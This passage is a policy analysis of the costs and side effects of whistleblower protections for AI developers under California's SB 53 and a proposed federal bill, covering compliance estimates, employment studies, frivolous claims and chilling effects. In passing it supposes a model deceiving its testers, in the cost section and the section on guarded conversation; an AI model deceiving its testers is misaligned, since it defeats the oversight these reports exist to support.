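There seems to be no published figure for the cost of these duties. The table gives rough estimates, all of them assumptions, for a hypothetical large developer with 300 covered employees and 10 internal reports a year.

| Task | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly notice | 20 hours to prepare and track it, plus 5 minutes for each employee | 45 |
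| Upkeep of the anonymous channel | Software, testing and security checks | 150 |
| Investigations | 60 hours for each report | 600 |
| Monthly updates | Each report stays open for three months, at one hour per update | 30 |
| Quarterly briefings | 10 hours to prepare each, and half an hour for each of 10 officers and directors | 60 |
| Total | | 885 |

This is about half of one person's work year. At $200 an hour, it would cost $177,000, or roughly 0.035 percent of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the cost would be under 0.4 percent of that company's revenue.

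Investigations make up two-thirds of the total cost and are the hardest part to predict. A complaint about a missing document might take an afternoon to investigate, while a claim that a model had deceived its testers could occupy several engineers for weeks. A responsible company would want to investigate such a claim even without a law, so it is debatable how much of this cost comes from SB 53.

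A frontier developer with less revenue only has to provide the notice. With 60 covered employees, this would take 25 hours a year under the same assumptions, or about three working days.

### How other rules compare

Most of SB 53's burden comes from its transparency rules, and other proposals would require more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Great American AI Act would require third-party audits of large developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these would take place twice a year.

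| Rule | What the company must do | Who must do it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Not punish protected reports or block them by contract | Every frontier developer (SB 53); employers of any size (federal bill, not law) | Whenever someone reports |
| Notice of rights | Display a notice or write to covered employees | Every frontier developer | Continuously, or once a year |
| Anonymous channel | Take reports, update the reporter and brief officers and directors | Large developers | Always open; updates monthly, briefings quarterly |
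| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and explain major changes | Large developers | Review yearly; publish changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Publish basic facts about a model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Every frontier developer | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model |
| Internal-use risks | Send summaries of assessments to the Office of Emergency Services | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
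| Incident reports | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Let independent auditors check compliance | Large developers (Great American AI Act, a draft) | Twice a year |
| Limits on release | Assess a model and hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Developers under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | Before release |
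| Government review | Let federal agencies examine a new model | Companies that volunteer, under a 2026 executive order | Around release |

The whistleblower duties are the only ones in the table that require no technical work on models. To publish a risk assessment, a company needs people who can test whether a model helps users create a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. Twelve specialists working on one model for four weeks would spend 1,920 hours, more than twice the yearly estimate for all the whistleblower duties. This figure is also a guess, and most leading developers were already running such tests before SB 53 required them to publish summaries.

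Limits on release can cost a company far more than staff time does. For example, a company that expects a new model to bring in $50 million a month would postpone that much revenue if it had to wait a month for approval, and it might lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Posting a workplace notice carries no such risk. Neither California nor Congress has enacted a rule specifically for frontier developers that requires approval before release, and Roll Call describes the federal reviews as voluntary.

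Whistleblower protection has a low cost, but it is not a substitute for the other rules. It brings out information only when someone speaks up, while an audit examines a company whether or not anyone there is worried.

### Testing the claim of a small burden

The claim that these laws burden companies little is true only if the duties are few, fall on large companies, do not interfere with technical decisions, and do not distort hiring and dismissal.

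The duties are few, and industry groups complained more about their clarity than their number. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted a bright-line rule. They wrote that experimental research involves real disagreement about what counts as a risk, and that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective for a company to know when a report qualifies.

They had a point, although they exaggerated how well older laws covered the subject. Their letter says that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but that act covers fraud. Still, lawyers seem to find SB 53 confusing. Greenberg Traurig misreads the rule on notices, and CEB's guide tells companies to send incident reports to the Attorney General, when SB 53 names the Office of Emergency Services. Such uncertainty costs companies money because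 they pay for advice and then do more than they need to.

Uncertainty about whether a report was protected matters less for a company that does not retaliate. The question becomes urgent only when the company wants, perhaps for a good reason, to discipline someone who recently raised a concern.

Most of the burden falls on large companies. The $500 million revenue threshold for the anonymous channel includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large. Legislators had earlier set the threshold at $100 million. The ban and the notice apply to developers with any level of revenue, but only if they have themselves used, or plan to use, the required computing power. A start-up that adapts another developer's model with much less computing power therefore seems to fall outside the act.

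The federal bill, by contrast, covers employers of any size. A five-person start-up would not have to file anything, but if a former employee sued, defending the case would strain its finances far more than it would strain OpenAI's.

Neither text specifies which tests a company should run or what result should stop a release. The protections could still affect these decisions indirectly. A company that fears reports might show alarming results to fewer people, or skip tests that might produce them. Either response would make its models less safe, and hiding results from its own engineers would also make their work harder. No data show whether companies have done either.

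SB 53's narrow coverage gives companies an incentive to assign formal responsibility for safety to fewer staff, or to hire outside testers, because either could reduce the number of people protected. A law that covered everyone would remove this incentive.

### Studies of wrongful-discharge laws

Economists have studied whether the protections distort hiring and dismissal, though not for AI. An employer who finds it harder to dismiss people may hire fewer of them, or keep poor performers. Bullock and Arnold think it "highly unlikely" that a ban on retaliation could significantly hinder innovation, but they offer no data.

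The best evidence comes from the exceptions to at-will employment that American state courts adopted, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. There are three main ones:

- The public-policy exception bars an employer from dismissing someone for a reason that offends established public policy, such as refusing to break the law.
- The implied-contract exception holds an employer to promises of job security that it never wrote into a contract, for instance a statement in a staff handbook that it dismisses people only for good cause.
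- The good-faith exception, which fewer states adopted, bars dismissals in bad faith, such as firing a saleswoman just before her commission is due.

States adopted these exceptions in different years, so economists can compare changes in a state after a ruling with changes over the same period in states without one. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab did this in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006). They found that the implied-contract exception reduced the share of people in work by 0.8 to 1.7 percent. In a state where 60 of every 100 adults had jobs, that would mean about 0.5 to 1 fewer jobs per 100 adults. They found no robust effect on employment or wages from the public-policy or good-faith exceptions.

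Of the exceptions to at-will employment, the public-policy exception most resembles whistleblower protection. Both forbid a few reasons for dismissal and leave an employer free to act on any other. The implied-contract exception is the only one that clearly reduced employment, but it is also the least like SB 53. It is much broader, because it can require an employer to show a good reason for every dismissal.

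That is reassuring, but the result doesn't fully carry over to SB 53. A study of whole states could miss a large effect on frontier developers, which employ only a tiny part of California's workforce. Claims under SB 53 are also easier to win than ordinary public-policy claims, because the company must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. A manager might therefore hesitate longer before dismissing a covered employee than the older results suggest. But California's courts had recognised a public-policy exception long before SB 53, so the act changes employers' position there less than the first such ruling did.

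In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (2014), Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that innovation, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them, rose after states adopted wrongful-discharge laws, particularly the good-faith exception. They attribute the rise to employees putting more effort into risky projects when an employer cannot dismiss them after a success to avoid sharing the rewards.

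An AI researcher whose shares have not yet vested could face that danger. But a whistleblower law would protect her only if she had made a report, so it gives most inventors no extra security. The study gives reason to doubt that every limit on dismissal must harm a research industry, but it is not evidence that SB 53 will increase innovation. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at companies that keep many of their best methods secret.

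Given the two studies, a narrow ban on retaliation is unlikely to seriously harm hiring or research. Neither can rule out a small effect on safety teams, where the ban matters most. To detect one, researchers would need to compare hiring and dismissals on those teams before and after January 2026, but only the companies have the records.

### Support from opponents of AI regulation

A rule that doesn't regulate products can appeal to people who oppose most rules for AI. Bullock and Arnold report that two "libertarian-minded" commentators, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy analyst Dean Ball, reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53.

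Ball had already worked on the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. In October 2024, weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, they published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast episode with both men, describes their four proposals as focused on transparency and whistleblower protections. The two could agree on these because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and someone who fears catastrophe both have reason to want better evidence. Ball later advised on the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement SB 53, and Ziosi and her co-authors note that he now works at OpenAI.

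Jay Obernolte is the most striking supporter in Congress. He sponsored the House version of the federal whistleblower bill in 2025, while he was also leading the push for a proposal to preempt state AI laws. LawAI reports that he then tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan. The two positions are compatible because a national whistleblower rule gives companies one standard instead of many. It may also help win over Democrats who would not accept preemption alone, though this is an inference from the negotiations, not something Obernolte has said.

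Whistleblower protection also has supporters who have no particular view on AI. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* reports that the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus has more than thirty members from both parties. For a senator such as Chuck Grassley, who has worked on whistleblower protection in other industries, an AI bill extends a familiar principle to another industry.

The history of SB 53 suggests that industry minded the whistleblower rules less than the rest of the bill. In April 2025 the bill contained only those rules and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition and approved it 13–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By July the bill also contained transparency duties, and an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection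 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that companies were happy with the whistleblower rules. They may not have bothered to fight a bill at such an early stage, and when they did engage, some of their objections were about whistleblowers.

Approval has also not produced a federal law. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the federal bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. No action on the bill has been reported since its introduction, although Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. AI bills often stall in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if few people oppose the whistleblower bill, few may be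 willing to put political effort into passing it.

### Cheap because it changes little?

Critics of SB 53 attribute its low cost and wide support to weakened protections. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that late amendments left many insiders who might embarrass companies unprotected. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough to qualify. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower protections concerning.

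The Public Press overstates one limit of SB 53 when it compares the act with other laws, saying that it does not protect employees who report before harm occurs. This confuses critical safety incidents, most of which do require harm, with catastrophic risks, which covered employees may report in advance. Senator Wiener correctly told the newspaper that the act covers both situations, but the high threshold makes the protection much weaker than his answer implied.

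The critics are right that the amendments removed protection from many people, but that doesn't mean the law requires little of developers. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, warned the US Senate in 2024 that lobbyists would ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may". In SB 53's whistleblower sections, developers must still give notice and run a reporting channel, though these duties now benefit fewer people.

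A broader law would still have been inexpensive to administer. If the hypothetical developer had to notify all 3,000 of its staff and open the channel to them, and it received 40 reports a year instead of 10, the work would rise from 885 hours to 3,000 on the same assumptions. The cost would rise from $177,000 to $600,000, which is 0.12 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Lowering the threshold of danger would add some investigations without creating new kinds of duties.

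Casado and Ball's early support did not depend on narrowing the group of protected employees. The version they welcomed covered all employees and required every developer within its scope to provide an anonymous channel, though it set a higher threshold for danger, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

A state can protect more people without adding whistleblowing duties for developers. New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers, but the Public Press reports that the state will protect their employees through its existing whistleblower law, which defines danger more broadly than California's act. California's act protects fewer warnings, though it requires large developers to set up a reporting channel and brief their boards.

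Narrowing SB 53 saved companies little paperwork and mainly reduced the number of people who could safely report them. Some of the reports it discouraged would have been mistaken or unfair, and companies have a legitimate interest in avoiding those. But the law exists because an accurate report of a serious danger also hurts the company, which may have to delay a product or correct a public statement.

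## Frivolous suits, mistaken alarms and other costs

The law treats whether an employee was right about a danger separately from whether her employer retaliated against her for reporting it. A tester whose warning turns out to be mistaken may still win a retaliation suit if she had good grounds for the warning. Even if her warning was accurate, her suit may be hopeless, for instance because her employer dismissed her before she reported anything.

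| | Example | Does the law protect her? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frivolous suit | She sues over a dismissal that came before her report | No, though nothing stops her from filing | The company pays for its defence and usually recovers little |
| Honest claim that fails | Her report was protected, but the company proves it would have dismissed her anyway | She loses, but without a penalty | Each side usually pays its own lawyers |
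| Mistaken but reasonable warning | One test suggests that a model gives expert help with a pathogen, and a better test shows that it does not | Yes | The company and the receiving office pay to check it |
| Knowingly false warning | She invents the test result | No | The company and the office pay to check it, and she may lose her job |

Legislators deliberately protect employees whose warnings turn out to be mistaken, because employees who were protected only when they were right would wait for proof before reporting. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by the economists Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, cites a comparison of 23 countries which found that whistleblowers often keep their protection even when it turns out that nobody did anything wrong.

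That choice requires people to spend time checking warnings. If a company spends 60 hours on each warning at $200 an hour, as in the earlier estimate of compliance costs, each check costs $12,000. If only one warning in 20 is accurate, the company spends $240,000 for each accurate one. That is small compared with the harms SB 53 addresses. Delaying a release would cost far more, but SB 53 gives officials no power to order a delay because of a report.

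The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed SB 53, objected that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group feared that developers would face liability or investigation over what a model might do rather than what it had done. The fear of investigation is reasonable. Liability is less of a concern, because a mistaken report does not make a company liable unless the company has broken one of its own duties or retaliated.

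Protections that require a reasonable belief do not cover a knowingly false report, because no one can reasonably believe what she has made up. Lying to a federal official about something material is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. California makes it a misdemeanour to tell the Attorney General about a crime one knows did not happen. But an employee who invents a danger that breaks no law has not reported a crime, so losing her job may be the main penalty she faces.

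### A report as cover for poor work

An engineer who expects to be fired for poor work could report a risk to the Attorney General and tell her manager about the report. Any later dismissal would then look like retaliation, so the company may keep her on to avoid a lawsuit, or pay her to leave quietly. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a study of New York City's government which found that some poorly performing employees filed whistleblower claims to keep their jobs longer or to harass their supervisors.

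An engineer who reports a problem to protect her job may still be telling the truth. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a practitioner who described people raising issues that had some merit, but to protect themselves after marginal performance. Whether or not the report is true, the company may dismiss her for poor work if it can prove that it would have done so without the report.

Proving that is expensive, so a company may pay to settle a weak claim. Suppose its lawyers think the engineer has a 5 percent chance of winning $900,000, and expect a full defence to cost $500,000. Fighting the case would cost the company $545,000 on average, plus her legal fees if she won. Settling for $100,000 would cost far less, even though the company is 95 percent likely to win.

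The engineer's position is weaker than this suggests. Her claim is worth $45,000 on average before legal fees, so few lawyers would take it to trial for a share of the award. If the company knows that, it can offer much less than $100,000 or refuse to pay. It also has reason to refuse because employees who hear that weak claims earn $100,000 may bring more of them. But an AI company may still pay to avoid handing over its internal messages.

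### What stops a bad claim

Requiring a reasonable belief excludes obviously invented claims, but it works less well on technical subjects. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that a judge may find it hard and costly to assess a claim that depends on complex inside information, and that an allegation without merit can still look reasonable. This is a serious problem for AI, where competent experts disagree about what a test result means.

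Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would provide a second check. The bill borrows its procedures from an aviation law that bars the department from investigating unless the complaint makes a basic case that a protected report contributed to the employer's action. The department must also stop if the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

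An employee could get around this check by asking for a hearing after investigators dismiss her complaint. Under the U.S. Senate text, a preliminary dismissal that she has challenged is not a "final decision", so she could still sue after 180 days, even if the department thought her complaint worthless. SB 53 has no such check.

In court, a judge can dismiss a claim early if it would fail even if everything the employee alleged were true. An employee who reported only to a newspaper, or who admitted that no one at the company knew of her report, would probably lose this way. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the judge can also end a case that no reasonable jury could decide in the employee's favour. This second ruling is harder for the company to get because, to defend itself, it must prove that it was highly likely to have dismissed the employee anyway. If a jury could reasonably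 doubt that, the case goes to trial.

Courts can sanction the worst cases. Federal Rule 11 requires whoever signs a court filing to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. If the filing has no proper basis, the other side can ask for a penalty, but must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw it. California has a similar rule. A lawyer who realises that a claim is hopeless can therefore usually drop it without penalty, but the company is still left with the legal bills it has already run up.

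A company could also ask for its legal fees, but the amounts differ greatly from one law to another.

| Law | What the employer can recover | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aviation law, whose procedures the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the federal bill borrow | Lawyers' fees, if the Labor Department finds the complaint frivolous or in bad faith | $1,000 |
| Food Safety Modernization Act | The same | $1,000 |
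| False Claims Act, on fraud against the federal government | Reasonable lawyers' fees, if the government did not join the suit and it was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or mainly meant to harass | No fixed limit |
| SB 53 | Nothing under its own fee rule, which benefits only employees who win | Not applicable |

An award of $1,000 covers 2 percent of a $50,000 legal bill and will not deter anyone who hopes for a large settlement. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that high enough fines would deter claims that are easy to recognise as fraudulent.

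High fines for frivolous claims could also deter good ones, because an employee has to decide whether to sue before she knows what a judge will think. If she might have to pay the company's $500,000 legal bill, she could abandon a good claim over a small chance that a judge would call it frivolous. The cap protects her from that risk at the Labor Department. A better compromise would lift the cap only when the employer proves that she knowingly lied about the facts. An honest employee could be fairly confident of avoiding that finding, so the higher fines would mainly deter fraudulent claims.

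### What the claims might cost

There seem to be no published figures for what AI companies spend defending retaliation claims, so the numbers below are assumptions. A developer with 4,000 staff and $500 million in annual revenue would face four claims a year if one in every 1,000 employees brought one. If three ended early at a cost of $50,000 each and the fourth cost $500,000 to fight, the total would be $650,000, or 0.13 percent of revenue.

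If the mix of cheap and expensive claims stays the same, the cost rises in step with the number of claims.

| Claims a year per 1,000 staff | Claims a year | Cost of defence | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | $65,000 | 0.013% |
| 1 | 4 | $650,000 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 20 | $3.25 million | 0.65% |
| 10 | 40 | $6.5 million | 1.3% |

The claim rate in the first row is close to the national rate of complaints to OSHA, which was about 0.1 per 1,000 workers in fiscal 2025 (14,125 complaints from a private workforce of roughly 135 million). The national rate leaves out suits filed directly in state courts, and AI researchers may be more willing to sue than most workers. Still, defence would not cost the company 1 percent of its revenue until the claim rate reached about 7.7 per 1,000, more than 70 times the national rate.

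The total also depends on how much a fought claim costs. Trevor Murray's long case against UBS cost $1.77 million on his side alone. If the one fought claim cost the developer $2 million, the total would be $2.15 million, or 0.43 percent of its revenue.

These sums probably overstate what a new law would add. They count every claim, including those by employees who did suffer retaliation. Many of these employees could already have sued under section 1102.5 or for a dismissal that violated public policy. SB 53's new sections also cover only some of the staff. If 400 of the 4,000 were covered, a rate of one claim per 1,000 employees a year would mean about one claim under those sections every two and a half years.

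The conclusion changes for small companies, which the federal bill would cover. At the same rate, a start-up with 20 staff and $5 million in revenue would expect one claim every 50 years. But fighting one at a cost of $500,000 would take a tenth of its revenue for the year, and even an early dismissal would take 1 percent. Many employers have insurance against employment claims, which spreads the cost over time, but a young company may not.

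### An experiment on false reports

Mechtenberg and colleagues used a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment to test the idea that employees use reports as cover. The experiment had 648 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. They played 30 rounds in groups of four, each with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions.

The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, but doing so harmed the third party. The employee saw whether the employer had broken the rule and chose whether to ask for an investigation. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had asked. The prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, and lost 10 more points by not investigating a guilty employer than by investigating one. A guilty employer who was caught was fined 60 points.

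Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40. Strong employees produced 80 points, weak ones 30 and a replacement 70, so the employer had good reason to replace a weak employee and keep a strong one. In one version of the game, the employer could dismiss any employee. In another, an employee who had made any report, true or false, kept her job.

The model predicts that weak employees with this protection will always report, even when the employer is innocent, because they would lose their jobs if they stayed silent. It also predicts that more people will report real wrongdoing, so that prosecutors catch more of it and employers commit less. The experiment confirmed the predictions about reporting but not those about detection and deterrence.

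| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Weak employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% |
| Strong employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% |
| Weak employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Strong employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Wrongdoing that prosecutors missed | 29% | 38% |

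Protecting employees did not significantly reduce how often employers broke the rule. This may be because false reports made prosecutors sceptical, as the share of reports that were accurate fell from 71 to 58 percent. In an earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), the same economists blamed fraudulent claims for weakening prosecutors' incentive to investigate.

The published version is more cautious about that explanation because two further variants of the game cast doubt on it. In one, a report protected the employee only if the prosecutor investigated it. In the other, the investigation also had to find wrongdoing. This added condition cut false reports by weak employees from 72 to 19 percent and raised the share of accurate reports from 54 to 76 percent, yet prosecutors investigated 79 percent of reports in both variants. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors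 may underestimate how informative a report is once they know that the employee has protection.

Copying the stricter condition into law would be a mistake. In the game, the investigation revealed the truth at once, but a real employee might wait years for a finding and have no protection in the meantime. An employee who warned of a danger that broke no law might never get a finding.

The false-report rates are a poor forecast for AI companies. In the game, every report counted as reasonable and gave the employee complete immunity from dismissal, whereas SB 53 lets a company dismiss her for reasons it can prove. Participants also lost nothing by making a false report. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false claims in real workplaces, where making one may damage an employee's career and friendships. The game better illustrates what could happen if the filters failed completely.

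The results changed when the economists made replacements no more productive than weak employees, which gave employers less reason to dismiss anyone who stayed silent. Protection then reduced wrongdoing by employers with weak employees from 50 to 32 percent, although 61 percent of those employees would still report an innocent employer. A company that struggles to replace its safety researchers may be closer to this version than to the first.

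### Whether larger rewards bring weaker suits

The best evidence from lawsuits comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 such suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

Rulings by three appeals courts, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, increased what whistleblowers in those courts' regions could expect to gain. Dey and colleagues compared courts in those regions with courts elsewhere, before and after each ruling. If money mainly attracts opportunists, the additional suits should have been weaker than the existing ones.

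The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department, which examines each suit in secret before deciding whether to join it, spent 36.5 percent longer on the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2 percent and the share that settled by 3 percent. Dey and colleagues conclude that larger rewards did not mainly bring meritless suits.

Most of the suits still failed, with fewer than 30 percent ending in a settlement. Dey and colleagues take this as a sign that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. They were more pessimistic in an earlier draft, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), writing that the low settlement rate raised the concern that such programmes "trigger many meritless allegations".

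The two findings are compatible because one is about the average suit and the other is about the suits that larger rewards added. Suppose a court received 1,000 suits a year, of which 300 settled, and a ruling then raised the number of suits to 1,069. If the settlement rate rose by 3 percent, from 30 to 30.9 percent, about 330 would settle. The 69 extra suits would come with about 30 extra settlements, a higher rate than the original 30 percent.

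Settlements are an imperfect measure of a suit's merit. The 1994 ruling limited the Justice Department's power to block a settlement in a case it had not joined, which could have led to more settlements even if the suits were no stronger. Dey and colleagues note that the department might also have joined more cases to prevent collusion between the two sides. Longer investigations could mean the suits were more promising, or just that the same number of officials had more suits to read.

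Even if the conclusion is right, a reward programme is an imperfect guide to a law that offers only protection. A baseless suit brings no reward unless the defendant pays to end it, but an employee who wants protection from retaliation may benefit as soon as she files her report, whether or not it is true. Protection could therefore attract some weak claims that rewards do not. But it offers no windfall to an employee whose job is safe, and people outside the company have no reason to seek it.

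Unlike AI whistleblower laws, the False Claims Act also bars suits that copy an earlier one, relate to an existing enforcement action or rely on facts already public. Claims under the Act are also easier to check, because officials can compare an invoice with what the government received. Dey and colleagues compared larger rewards with smaller ones, so their study does not show what happens when employees gain protection for the first time.

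They also found that whistleblowers' annual incomes, which they estimated from the neighbourhoods where the whistleblowers lived, were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower than those of similar colleagues one, five and ten years after the whistleblowers sued. This is relevant to both kinds of law, because an employee who files a false report to save her job risks a similar loss, with no reward to make up for it. That risk should deter people who have other options, but not someone who expects to be unemployable anyway.

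### The office that reads the reports

A bad report takes up time that the receiving office could have spent on a good one, and a few people can create much of this burden. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the agency received about 27,000 whistleblower tips that year, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

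Without those two, tips rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. The agency received a record total of 53,753 tips, complaints from the public and referrals from other bodies in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

More tips do not necessarily lead to more enforcement. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, but the agency's enforcement leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases.

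The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more claims for a reward that are frivolous or have no plausible connection between the tip and the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. The SEC says such claims drain resources and slow its review of better ones. But the rule covers claims for rewards, not tips, so it does not stop someone from sending thousands of tips without asking for a reward. An office that pays no rewards could not use this penalty because it would have no claims to refuse.

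Bulk tips from one sender are easy to recognise, and staff can group them and read a sample. A hundred plausible reports from a hundred different people would be much harder to handle, and language models now make such reports easy to write. An AI office could ask each person to confirm privately that she works for a developer, for instance through a lawyer who does not reveal her name. It could also ask for details that a real insider can usually supply quickly: the date of a test, the model's name and who saw the result.

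California's reporting channel for covered employees will probably stay small because few people qualify to use it. In September 2025 the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb the expense. The estimate covered the whole bill, which at that stage also required companies to report safety incidents to the department, so it is probably too high for employees' reports alone. If five developers each produced ten outside reports a year, each of the eight staff would handle about six.

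Staff may lack expertise more than time. The eight posts were for lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries, who may be unable to tell a good biological test from a bad one. If so, they will take longer to separate mistaken warnings from accurate ones. The separate channel at the Office of Emergency Services is more exposed to a flood of poor reports because anyone may use it to report a safety incident. The number of reports either office has received is unconfirmed.

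### Managers who hesitate

A manager who wants to dismiss someone may hesitate if that person has recently reported a risk. The company would have to prove its reasons by clear and convincing evidence, so its lawyers may advise waiting until the record is stronger. Keeping a poorly performing engineer who earns $300,000 a year for an extra six months costs $150,000 in salary. If she works on a safety team, her colleagues may also have to check her work, and she may miss a real danger in testing.

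The law is partly meant to make employers hesitate before dismissing someone who has made a report. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, employers dismissed 30 percent of strong employees who had made a report without protection, although each dismissal lost them 10 points in production. They almost never dismissed strong employees who had stayed silent. If real managers sometimes retaliate in the same way, making them justify a dismissal prevents some unfair dismissals as well as delaying some fair ones.

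A company can reduce the harm by recording problems with an employee's work when they occur. If she reports a risk in May and loses her job in June, a warning written in March is strong evidence that the dismissal was not retaliation. The company can also have the dismissal reviewed by someone who does not know about the report. Neither precaution helps much when the problem appears only after the report, which is when a careful manager is most likely to wait too long to act.

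To learn whether managers of AI safety teams have become too cautious about firing people, researchers would need to know how long companies took to dismiss poor performers who had made reports, compared with similar employees who had not. The companies have not published these figures.

### Guarded conversation

People may also write less freely if they think a colleague could send their messages to the government. Safety research depends on speculation. A researcher may write that a model "could be trying to deceive us" long before she knows whether it is, and a colleague may reply with an innocent explanation. If either of them starts writing every message for an outside reader, or moves the discussion to a phone call, the team may spot fewer problems and keep a poorer record of the ones it finds.

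Laboratory games offer some support for the worry that protecting whistleblowers makes managers trust employees less. When reports were already anonymous, also protecting the employee's earnings halved the share of participants in the manager's role who chose to cooperate with the employee. Neither anonymity nor earnings protection had a clear effect on its own. The participants were students who changed partners each round, so the result may not apply to colleagues who have worked together for years.

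Fear of retaliation also makes people guarded. A junior tester may leave an alarming result out of her summary, or wait for someone senior to mention it first. Protecting reports to managers gives her a reason to speak up earlier. So a whistleblower law could make senior staff more careful and junior staff more open, and nobody has measured which effect is larger at an AI company.

A right to report outside the company does not necessarily lead employees to bypass it, either. In Dey and colleagues' study, larger rewards for suing did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the matter internally. According to the 2019 draft, about half did so before contacting the government, and whistleblowers at companies with weaker governance were less likely to. A developer can therefore encourage employees to raise concerns internally first by responding to the concerns it receives.

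How guarded people need to be also depends on who receives a report. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a researcher whose rough speculation reaches the Attorney General's office may have to explain it but is unlikely to see it in a newspaper unless someone leaks it. Officials could further reduce the need for caution by treating early speculation as a reason to ask for test results rather than as an admission that the company knew of a danger. If they quoted it against the company in their first case, developers' lawyers would tell staff to stop writing such things down.
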